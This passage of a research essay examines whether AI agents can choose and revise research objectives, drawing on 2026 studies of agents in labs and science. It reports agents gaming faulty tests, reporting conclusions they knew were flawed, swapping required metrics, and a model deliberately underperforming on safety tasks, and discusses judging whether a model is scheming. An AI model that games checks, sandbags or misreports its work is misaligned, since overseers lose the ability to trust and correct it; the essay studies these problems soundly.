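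Agents have also changed course while their score was still rising. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes an automated system at Amazon that trained a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning competition. Eight agents tried different training methods in each of four rounds, and another agent rewrote the search strategy between rounds. The system judged its progress with an internal test, and the competition's leaderboard provided an external one.

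In later rounds, the internal score reached a record 0.93 to 0.94. On equations, the model's weakest subject, it rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. But the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then looked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. Its final leaderboard score was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

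Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people had specified, in a rule the system could not edit, that the leaderboard was authoritative and that a gap between the two scores was informative. The system found that a proxy had stopped tracking the target people had given it, but it did not have to assess whether that target, the leaderboard, was a good measure of reasoning.

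Agents may never question a measure if they have no second one to compare it with. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent building a hierarchy of clusters. The agent raised its coherence score by making the clusters ever finer, until the hierarchy was unusable. The developers added a limit and another metric, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three usability criteria at once. They concluded that the criteria conflicted, and that the agent treated the metric "as ground truth, not as a design choice".

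### Faulty tests in programming

Evidence from programming is more controlled, because researchers can plant a fault in a test and see what an agent does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification.

On short programming problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the impossible tasks under a looser prompt, but only 1% when the prompt told it to evaluate the tests critically and stop if it found a flaw. On tasks from real software projects, it still passed 54% under a similarly strict prompt. Giving it the option to hand the task to a person and stop lowered that rate to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate much less.

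These rates do not directly measure how often agents notice a contradiction, since an agent that overlooked it and failed the test would also count as honest. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures this more directly by counting how often agents' final reports mentioned a conflict between their instructions and the tests, across 44 model versions. In runs without cheating, the share of reports that mentioned the conflict rose from 54.6% for versions released before July 2026 to 87.2% for later ones. Claude Opus 5 mentioned it in all 60 of its reports. About half of the reports from runs with cheating also mentioned the conflict, so many agents noticed the fault and exploited it anyway.

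*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight models on nine problems with real defects, such as a checker that rejects valid answers. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions. The table shows how often the models gamed the test.

| What the agents had | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Neither a reporting tool nor a policy | 23.6% |
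| A tool for reporting a defect | 15.0% |
| A written policy against gaming tests | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The agents solved about as many problems with the tool and the policy as without them, so they were not using reports as an excuse to give up. Their reports correctly identified the defect 99.4% of the time. However, Gomez offered the reporting tool only on defective problems, where an agent that reported every test would also have looked very good, so the experiment does not show how often agents would report a defect that isn't there.

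### Flaws in research designs

A mistaken research measure is usually harder to spot than a test that contradicts its specification. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers and had a model plant one flaw in a copy of each. In some copies the metric no longer matched the claim, and in others the comparison was unfair or the test data had leaked into training. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Models saw both versions and had to say which was sounder.

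Claude Opus 5 chose the original design over the flawed version in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. On a set of difficult pairs, models did better when they knew that one version contained a flaw, and better still when they knew what kind. They did worse when they had to score each design alone, which is closer to what an agent faces mid-project. Opus 5 then scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

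The models' explanations suggest that they often have trouble judging how much the flaw matters. They frequently named the relevant problem, but then excused it as standard practice or credited the flawed version for being more specific. Human reviewers' verdicts imply that about 86% of the pairs are valid, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Agents show a similar weakness when they review their own work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of agent software and model on 100 tasks based on scientific papers and benchmarks. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical problem in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In 68.1%, it had replaced the metric the task required with one it could reach.

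An agent predicting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would need reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. According to its own review, the neural network was almost certainly broken and the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable". The agent could have retrained the network or added a simpler comparison, but it left the 22.4% figure at the top of the abstract.

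The exact percentages are uncertain because another agent classified the failures. That classifier agreed well with human experts across 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75), but Fei and colleagues did not report its agreement on each kind of failure, and they have less confidence in the category that includes agents ignoring their own criticism. They suggest that software could reject an agent's report until the agent had changed either the result or the claim. That might work for problems the agent has written down, but not for those it never noticed.

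Revising the question seems harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents struggled to find new approaches after results falsified their first hypotheses. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, found that agents changed the task without being asked and accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence. Some of these changes might be reasonable in ordinary research, but a scientist who has specified a direction needs to know about them.

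### What a stronger test would measure

A good test of this ability needs sound objectives as well as flawed ones. The detection rate is the share of flawed objectives that an agent flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones it flags. The test also needs to measure whether the agent's replacement objective is better by a standard the agent did not choose.

Two studies report both of the first two rates. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a model could tell when an AI scientist pipeline had reported only the metrics that made its results look good. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for coding tests that require details missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. The table's last column is a calculation from the published rates that assumes 10 of every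 100 objectives are flawed.

| Check | Flawed cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective metrics, from the paper alone | 42% | 44% | 10% |
| Selective metrics, with logs and code | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Overly strict tests, GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 94% | 18% | 37% |
| Overly strict tests, when both models agree | 89% | 4% | 71% |

The model did no better than guessing when it saw only the paper. Even with the logs and code, more than three quarters of its warnings would be false, because sound objectives would greatly outnumber flawed ones. People might soon ignore the warnings. When two models had to agree that a coding test was flawed, most of the false alarms disappeared and only a few more flawed tests were missed.

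False warnings can be hard to identify. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, five models each audited 50 tasks in which experts had corrected 24 separate problems. Each model reported between 43 and 114 findings. The extra findings may include both false alarms and faults the experts missed. Missed faults are quite possible, since Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every benchmark paper they reviewed.

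Aggarwal and Hu also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests that both models had flagged. They accepted a new test only if it still rejected the original faulty program and accepted the known solutions. Of 2,186 solutions that the old tests had rejected, 61% passed the new ones. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, only 29% of the rejected solutions passed. This is good evidence that many of the original tests were too strict.

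The evidence that the new tests are better overall is weaker. A looser test lets more solutions through whether or not they are correct, and the researchers inspected only a small sample. One repaired test would accept a wrong file path as well as the right one. The cases were also fairly clear, and each came with a written specification to compare the test against. A research aim such as "make the chatbot honest" gives a model much less guidance.

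Benchmark developers already use such audits, but usually leave the final decision to people. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) combined audits by agents with human review, and repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), agents proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and its maintainers chose which to accept.

A stronger test for research could give agents a mix of sound and flawed metrics without saying which were which, and record what they flagged before and after seeing results. Some agents would then work towards the original metric and others towards the agents' replacement. Judges who had seen neither metric would compare the finished work. In Arcadia Impact's backdoor task, for example, outside researchers could write new training attacks and check whether backdoors developed with the agents' harder tests survived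 more often than those developed with the official test. Human researchers could attempt the same tasks for comparison, since people also miss flawed metrics and sometimes lower their standards when they revise a metric.

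## Whether formulation will remain a human contribution

Agents can sometimes improve an objective, but people still choose most of the objectives in research. They may do so because models choose badly, or because they want to keep the choice for themselves. In the first case, the human role will last only until models choose as well as people do. In the second, it could continue after models become better at the work, but people could also give it up earlier by approving whatever a model proposes.

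### Who decides inside the laboratories

AI companies will probably be among the first to hand over problem formulation to AI, since their researchers have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that people still set its priorities, choose which findings to follow up, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system.

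OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work to see what researchers were delegating, using categories from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its entries are too broad to track the automation of AI research, so Epoch AI listed more than 60 tasks at a leading AI company and grouped them into six phases. The last column of the table relates each phase to formulation and operationalization.

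| Phase | What it covers | Formulation involved |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing the question, and when to stop |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Making the question definite and choosing measures |
| Build | Code and datasets | Turning a measure into test data and scoring code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Little, apart from noticing that a metric misbehaves |
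| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Judging whether the result answers the question |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Stating what the measure shows |

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (researchers don't use it) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, which Epoch AI labels "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It divided tasks that need taste more finely than others because people disagree about how soon AI will do them.

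Between January and August 2026, the agents' output at OpenAI grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their tokens. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because planning would be a small share even if agents made every decision. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. The planning share also leaves out formulation done in other phases, such as choosing a metric while writing an evaluation.

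OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is more direct evidence, but it only establishes who has the authority to set them, not that agents would have chosen worse. The company also found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which could be anything from fixing a file path to changing the question.

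A second OpenAI report followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A person had decided that each task was worth doing, and researchers had changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

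AI agents' failures apparently extend beyond tasks that require judgment to some whose results can be checked. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Engineers can test such code by running it.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These attributions are approximate, because a researcher who talks to agents all day may not remember where an idea began.

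*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a comparable figure for Anthropic, where Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. As The Rundown AI explains, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which closely matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix, so the final decision stayed with the engineer.

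Anthropic's index weights each task by the human working time it takes, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If, hypothetically, choosing and defining projects took 10% of researchers' time, Claude could lead 90% of the work without choosing any projects.

If formulation were the only part left to humans, it would soon become the main constraint. In a project that used to take 100 hours, 10 of them for formulation, agents that did the rest 20 times as fast would cut the total to 10 + 90/20 = 14.5 hours. Formulation would then take up 69% of the time. OpenAI expects a similar shift, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks. A company whose research was limited by formulation would have a strong reason to automate it next.

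Outside evaluators have had only a partial view of this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

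The speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, according to a summary by the organisation Globaia. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

How academic scientists share problem formulation with AI depends on the stage of research. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. Those exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supplied the question or idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. All had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they may be keener on AI than their colleagues. They also may not have followed the suggestions they requested.

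### The case for a lasting human role

According to one argument, models should improve more slowly at choosing research questions than at answering them. Developers use some signal of success to train a model, or at least to find out which changes help. They have no reliable signal for a new research question, because its value may take years to appear and experts disagree in the meantime.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the premise about evaluation in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He distinguishes "number-go-up" tasks, where the aim is to raise a score, from ordinary empirical science and from conceptual research. He argues that scores are the easiest to evaluate, that people have a good record of evaluating empirical science, and that conceptual research is harder because people can often test it only by thinking about it. frmsaul (2026) applies the distinction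 to formulation in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, arguing that even if agents did every number-go-up task, people would still have to decide "which metrics are worth maximizing and why".

Carlsmith thinks the barrier need not be permanent. Agents that do empirical research could help automate conceptual work too, by testing methods for evaluating it. People can also evaluate the process behind a piece of research, much as they trust a colleague partly because they know how the colleague works. Choosing a measure is only partly conceptual, because a researcher can check whether a flattery score predicts what users call flattery, and a model can learn from the results.

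Developers can sometimes train a model on expert judgments even when the experts disagree. Suppose that each expert picks the better of two questions 60% of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority of 25 experts would then be right about 85% of the time, so a developer could train on majority verdicts even though no single expert is reliable. This works only if one question is better and the experts do not share a bias. Some of the disagreements in TASTE were about how to weigh importance against novelty. Adding more experts would show which weighting is most common, but not which is right.

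People may also know things that nobody has written down. A researcher might know that an instrument drifts in hot weather, that a rival group abandoned the same idea, or that a ministry will ignore any result about a certain region. Such facts can determine whether a question is worth asking. A model that learns from text doesn't have them, so people who do will probably choose better questions.

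However, the gap comes from limited access, which can change. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments on the company's own infrastructure, where local knowledge presumably matters a lot. Attendance fell in 2026 as colleagues reported that coding agents excelled at this troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. As agents run more experiments, they also leave a record of failures that people once had to remember.

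An AI system can also request information it lacks. People could remain indispensable as informants while the system formulated the problem, just as doctors make the diagnosis but rely on patients to tell them things about the illness that they don't know.

This reply works less well when the knowledge does not exist until somebody tries to formulate the problem. Simon's architect discovers requirements while designing, and a client may realize they dislike open kitchens only when they see one in a drawing. A model would have to show people several drafts and respond to their reactions. Most deep research agents are far from doing this, since they seldom ask even one question unless their designers build in a step for it.

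The argument from ownership applies even if models formulate problems as well as people do. An objective expresses somebody's ends, as the choice of weight did in the chatbot example. A model might predict the weight the researcher would choose, but that would not give it the right to make the choice. If the choice harms someone, a person or an institution has to answer for it, so a person must own the objective even if a model drafts it.

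Ownership may involve very little, though. A minister can own a policy that civil servants wrote, even without reading it. People also delegate the choice of goals entirely, as when a foundation gives a panel money to spend on whatever research the panel thinks best. The argument is a good reason to make somebody answerable, but it gives no reason to expect that this person will contribute anything to the question or that people will insist on their role.

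The owner of a research problem has more to decide in some fields than in others. Researchers training a language model mostly agree that it should predict text more accurately. A ministry evaluating school meals has to choose between nutrition, attendance and cost, and families may reasonably object to its choice.

### The case for automation

Models may be able to learn to choose good questions from people's past decisions, without a theory of what makes a question good. This requires that those decisions contain information about quality, that a model can extract it, and that future choices will call for similar judgment. Gong and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned model sorted pitches by journal tier more accurately than editors did, which supports the claim that models can extract this information. However, the model's accuracy on new articles depended on recent training data,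 so past judgments apply only partly to future choices. Journals also have no record of questions that nobody pursued.

A laboratory could keep better records by logging every proposal, including those people rejected, along with the results of the experiments it ran. A model could then learn from outcomes as well as from people's judgments. The laboratory would still have to carry out some rejected proposals to find out whether the rejections were right. The log would also reflect the company's priorities at the time, so a model trained on it might keep following them after the company had reason to change them.

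The speed of recent progress is another reason to expect automation. On SnyderBench, models went from weak to strong at study design within about a year, and the leading models in TasteVal have needed less and less computing time to match experts. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that study design would remain a human skill would soon have been wrong, and the same could happen with formulation.

So far, though, the models that improved greatly at design have improved much less at choosing questions. Design has standards that a textbook can state, such as comparing groups that are alike in other respects, and TasteVal provides a score. The progress in design makes it unwise to assume that a current weakness will last, but it is poor evidence about when this one will disappear.

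Wen and colleagues suggest a way to manage without taste, which is to try many directions and keep the ones that work. If each attempt has a probability *q* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose that an idea chosen by an expert works 30% of the time and an unselected idea works 2% of the time. Trying 18 unselected ideas then gives about the same chance of at least one success as trying one of the expert's, because 1 − 0.98¹⁸ is about 0.30. At $100 per attempt, the 18 cost $1,800, which may be less than the cost of the expert's time. At $1 million per attempt, they cost $18 million instead of $1 million for the expert's one idea, so the expert's judgment is worth a great deal.

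Real attempts are not independent, because agents left to themselves tend to converge on similar methods, so it would take more than 18.

Recognizing success is harder. If two of 100 attempts are good, and a test passes both of them along with 5% of the other 98, about seven attempts pass and only two of those are good. Making 1,000 attempts would produce about 20 good results among 69 that pass, which is the same proportion. Only a better test would raise it. When attempts take little effort, there is less need to choose ideas well but more need for a sound measure, and designing that measure is part of the work that agents were supposed to take over.

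Trying many directions also requires a goal to begin with. It can find a better way to train a strong model with a weak teacher, but it can't show that this was the right problem to work on.

### What the forecasts assume

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, while OpenAI describes it as working under human supervision. Both descriptions can be true if the system chooses questions within priorities that people set. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the core challenge is to automate research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". This suggests that Pachocki does not expect people to keep a role by default.

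The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Replacing the best researchers would take excellent research taste, including judgment about which problems to pursue. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. METR produced an estimate of this kind through its work at Anthropic, and much of the evidence for that estimate involves tasks with clear answers. A speedup on such tasks is only indirect evidence that models are learning to choose problems.

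The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Applying this forecast to formulation assumes that success on mathematical problems will carry over to fields where someone first has to decide what the problem is. In mathematics, by contrast, mathematicians had already stated the famous open problems, and software can check a formal proof.

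Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate Patel published later that month, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If full automation takes that long, some kinds of work could remain unautomated for years. Formulation could be one of them, but slow progress on any other essential task would delay full automation just as much.

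Anthropic presents scenarios instead of dates in *When AI builds itself*. As the news site The Decoder summarizes them, progress might stall, which Anthropic considers unlikely. Efficiency might instead keep rising while people control the direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI systems might come to develop their successors autonomously. Anthropic places itself on the second path. That scenario could hold whether or not people are better than models at choosing a direction.

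It is hard to say which forecast is closest. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is not enough evidence to forecast the automation of AI research. Evidence on formulation is probably even scarcer, because companies can count code, completed tasks and agent-hours much more easily than they can count decisions.

### Better, responsible or only ratifying

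People could remain better than models at problem formulation, remain responsible for it after models become better, or merely approve what models propose. One laboratory might pass through all three stages, and different fields could be at different stages.

People are most likely to remain better than AI systems at formulating problems where feedback is slow and the relevant knowledge is scattered. Researchers studying how school meals affect adult earnings may wait decades to learn whether they chose the right question. In machine learning, an agent can often try out a question overnight, so any human advantage there is probably less secure. People could also lose any advantage in operationalization before they lose it in choosing questions, since researchers can compare a proposed measure with other evidence.

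People would remain responsible only if they understood the alternatives and could refuse them. In the chatbot example, a model might devise both measures of flattery and work out the weight at which the ranking changes. The researcher would then decide whose interests mattered more, and that decision would determine which chatbot counted as worse, even though the model had done nearly all the technical work.

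People have a reason to keep formulating research problems even if AI systems are more skilled at it. As frmsaul notes, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A model that can do this could also propose questions that avoid an unwelcome finding, and scoring higher than people on a test of research taste would not rule that out.

Human approval becomes mere ratification when the outcome would have been the same without it. This may happen without anyone choosing it. Carlsmith points out that people need not delay automated research, because they could evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they see a problem. Whether this amounts to control depends on how closely they can examine the work. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an hour a day checking them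 would have about ten and a half minutes for each eight hours of agent work. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, which puts pressure on reviewers to approve faster.

Approval rates alone cannot show whether reviewers are taking responsibility for research objectives or merely signing off on them. Reviewers who accept 98% of proposed objectives may be careless, or the proposals may be very good. A laboratory could find out by adding a few objectives with known flaws to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. It could also have reviewers write down what they want to learn before they see a model's draft, then check whether they notice when the draft answers a different question.

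## What would be lost if models formulated the problems

A model that formulates a single problem as well as a good researcher could still do damage if everybody used it. Thousands of copies might choose the same question, or make the same mistake at every stage of checking. People would also lose what they gain from doing the work themselves. Tests of individual proposals don't measure these harms, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of large groups of agents, scientists who already use AI, and how people learn.

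### Fewer different questions

Agents that run on the same model share its training and tend to find the same papers, so they are likely to agree on which project is best. Even if each agent chooses sensibly, they may duplicate much of one another's work.

*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each chose an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped about as much as if they had been split evenly across 60 projects. With a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890.

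The figure of 890 makes more sense as a measure of how often two agents choose the same project. It can't be a count of the projects chosen, because there were only 120 agents. If agents choose at random among *N* equally likely projects, any two pick the same one with probability 1/*N*. The 120 agents form 7,140 pairs, so about 119 pairs would share a project if *N* is 60, but only about 8 if *N* is 890.

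To make the draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options, lists two or three example projects under each, and gives more weight to options with more promising work. A random number generator picks one option, and the agent repeats the process on narrower options until it has a single testable question. The draw seems to be essential, because agents that listed options and then picked their favourite did not choose clearly more varied questions than agents with no help.

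Averroes Labs could not measure how much is lost when agents are sent to projects they consider second best. In an invented example, one project has a 30% chance of success and nine others have 20% each. If ten agents all do much the same work on the 30% project, they produce 0.3 successes on average, while one agent on each project produces a total of 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.1. Spreading agents out loses this advantage if only one project in the field is worth doing, and duplicated work has some value as replication.

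The advice also works only if agents follow it. Averroes Labs put it in an open letter and tested roughly 50 versions on about 5,300 agents to see which they would act on when the letter appeared in their search results. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that made the draw from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Orders in the title or opening line made agents skip the letter, and OpenAI agents doing a literature review never opened it in 221 runs. A laboratory can avoid this problem by putting the advice in its own agents' prompts, but no one can do that for every laboratory.

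A random draw can only spread agents over the questions they think of, and that range may be narrow. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, using five agent designs and five models. Each idea started from five recent papers, and the prompts asked for novelty. The ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers from the same areas, measured by the average difference in meaning between pairs of texts. Although 90.4% of the ideas had a new method, only 10.5% had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers.

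Human researchers often continue existing lines of work too, and Tang and Yang don't report a comparable percentage for human papers in their main results. Four of the five models were also fairly small. But the ideas from GPT-5.4, the largest commercial model, were about 11% less varied than the human papers, so stronger models don't necessarily explore more widely.

Agents can also narrow one another's choices. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared papers and messages for twelve weeks. In controlled trials, agents that could see the others' scores tended to follow the early leaders instead of exploring. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Only 20% of their studies on it introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting,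 compared with 90% of human papers on the subject. Leading conferences had accepted those human papers, partly for their originality, so the comparison favours people. Model judges rated the agents' papers only 0.39 points below ordinary preprints for novelty on a 10-point scale.

Human scientists who use AI also seem to study a narrower range of topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI. It measured the range of topics covered by samples of papers, using numerical representations of the texts, as Zampa did. The median range was 4.63% narrower for AI papers than for others. AI papers also prompted 22% less engagement among scientists. Scientists who used AI published about three times as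 many papers as those who didn't, so they have little personal reason to stop using it.

This study is indirect evidence about automated formulation, because people chose the questions and mostly used older kinds of machine learning. It also compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it can't show what the same scientists would have studied without AI. Of the explanations Hao and colleagues examined, data availability fitted best, since research that uses AI is concentrated where data are plentiful.

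If so, an AI system that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, apparently did. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such shift in early drug development.

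Developers have their own reasons to make agents more varied. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with more diverse ideas tend to perform better. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) periodically split an agent into copies that kept its files but not its conversation, then continued from the copy with the highest score. On 13 long tasks, this beat picking the best of several separate runs by 44.4% for the same amount of computing. But such methods need a score to select the best copy, so they produce more varied solutions to a question that someone has already chosen.

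### Mistakes that every check misses

When different people write the question, the criteria and the answer, one of them may notice what another overlooked. A model that does all three lacks this check. If it takes flattery to mean undeserved praise, its criteria will be about praise, and a second copy of the model may miss the same things. Agreement among copies can then look like confirmation, as when nearly all the Codex agents measured trading volume in shares.

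In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to AI safety research. They consider a laboratory that uses AI agents to help judge whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The laboratory can't safely release the model to find out, so it has to choose proxies, such as honesty tests, and combine the results into an overall judgment. Neither task has clear criteria, and people make systematic errors in both. The paper argues that agents trained to win human approval will therefore tend to make the errors that people fail to notice, even if the agents are not scheming.

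Combining the results is especially difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the new model is safe. Together the papers seem convincing, but they may all depend on one theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose that the model is unsafe and each study has a 20% chance of missing this. In one case, the studies' errors are independent. In the other, the studies share an assumption that has a 15% chance of being false, and if it is false, they all miss the problem. If it is true, each study independently has a 5.9% chance of missing it, which keeps each study's total chance at 20%.

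| Number of studies | Chance that all miss the problem, independent errors | Chance that all miss the problem, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 15.0% |

When studies share an assumption, running more of them can never bring the risk below 15%. Testing the assumption would help more than running another seven. Similarly, if agents begin to write their own metrics, a flaw in one will carry over into all the research that optimizes for it.

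Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues mention that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light needed a medium to travel through, the luminiferous aether. They expect agents' errors to be more closely correlated than humans' because agents can share weights and training data, but they don't measure the difference. They also point out that physicists could correct their mistake through later experiments, whereas a laboratory that wrongly judged a model safe might find out only after releasing it.

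The society of 936 agents provides some evidence on the problem and a remedy. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Running code gave a more independent check. When an agent turned referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion.

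Code helped less with interpretation, because a script can recalculate a result without showing whether it has been misinterpreted. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed.

Using models from different companies should help, as it did when Aggarwal and Hu required two models to agree before calling a coding test too strict. But those models may still have learned from similar texts. People can also guard against false confidence by giving less weight to research whose errors are probably shared, but then a thousand automated papers might be worth only as much as a few dozen independent ones.

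### Answers without understanding

Twenty-five Fields medallists warned of a different loss in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Terence Tao posted on 11 September. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be a good proxy because nobody could solve one without new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. If AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark, the number of solutions can rise without mathematicians doing this later work, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

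Their complaint is mainly about solving problems that people had posed. It also applies to formulation, because someone had to decide that a solution counted as success. And it concerns where new questions come from, since a mathematician who understands why a theorem holds can ask what happens when one of its conditions fails.

In its July announcement *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI had written that progress depends on "researchers asking the right questions". Ten days after the declaration, the company announced an *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* to guide how it reviews and communicates results. By then, one of OpenAI's internal models had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

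On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 350 further findings, and it later corrected or withdrew some of the papers. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reported that mathematicians were divided between excitement and alarm. On 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics replied that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and noted that the advisory group's first statement had opened by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. Euronews reported that OpenAI then pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation. The advisory group and the money may help mathematicians absorb the results, but neither changes who decides which problems to work on.

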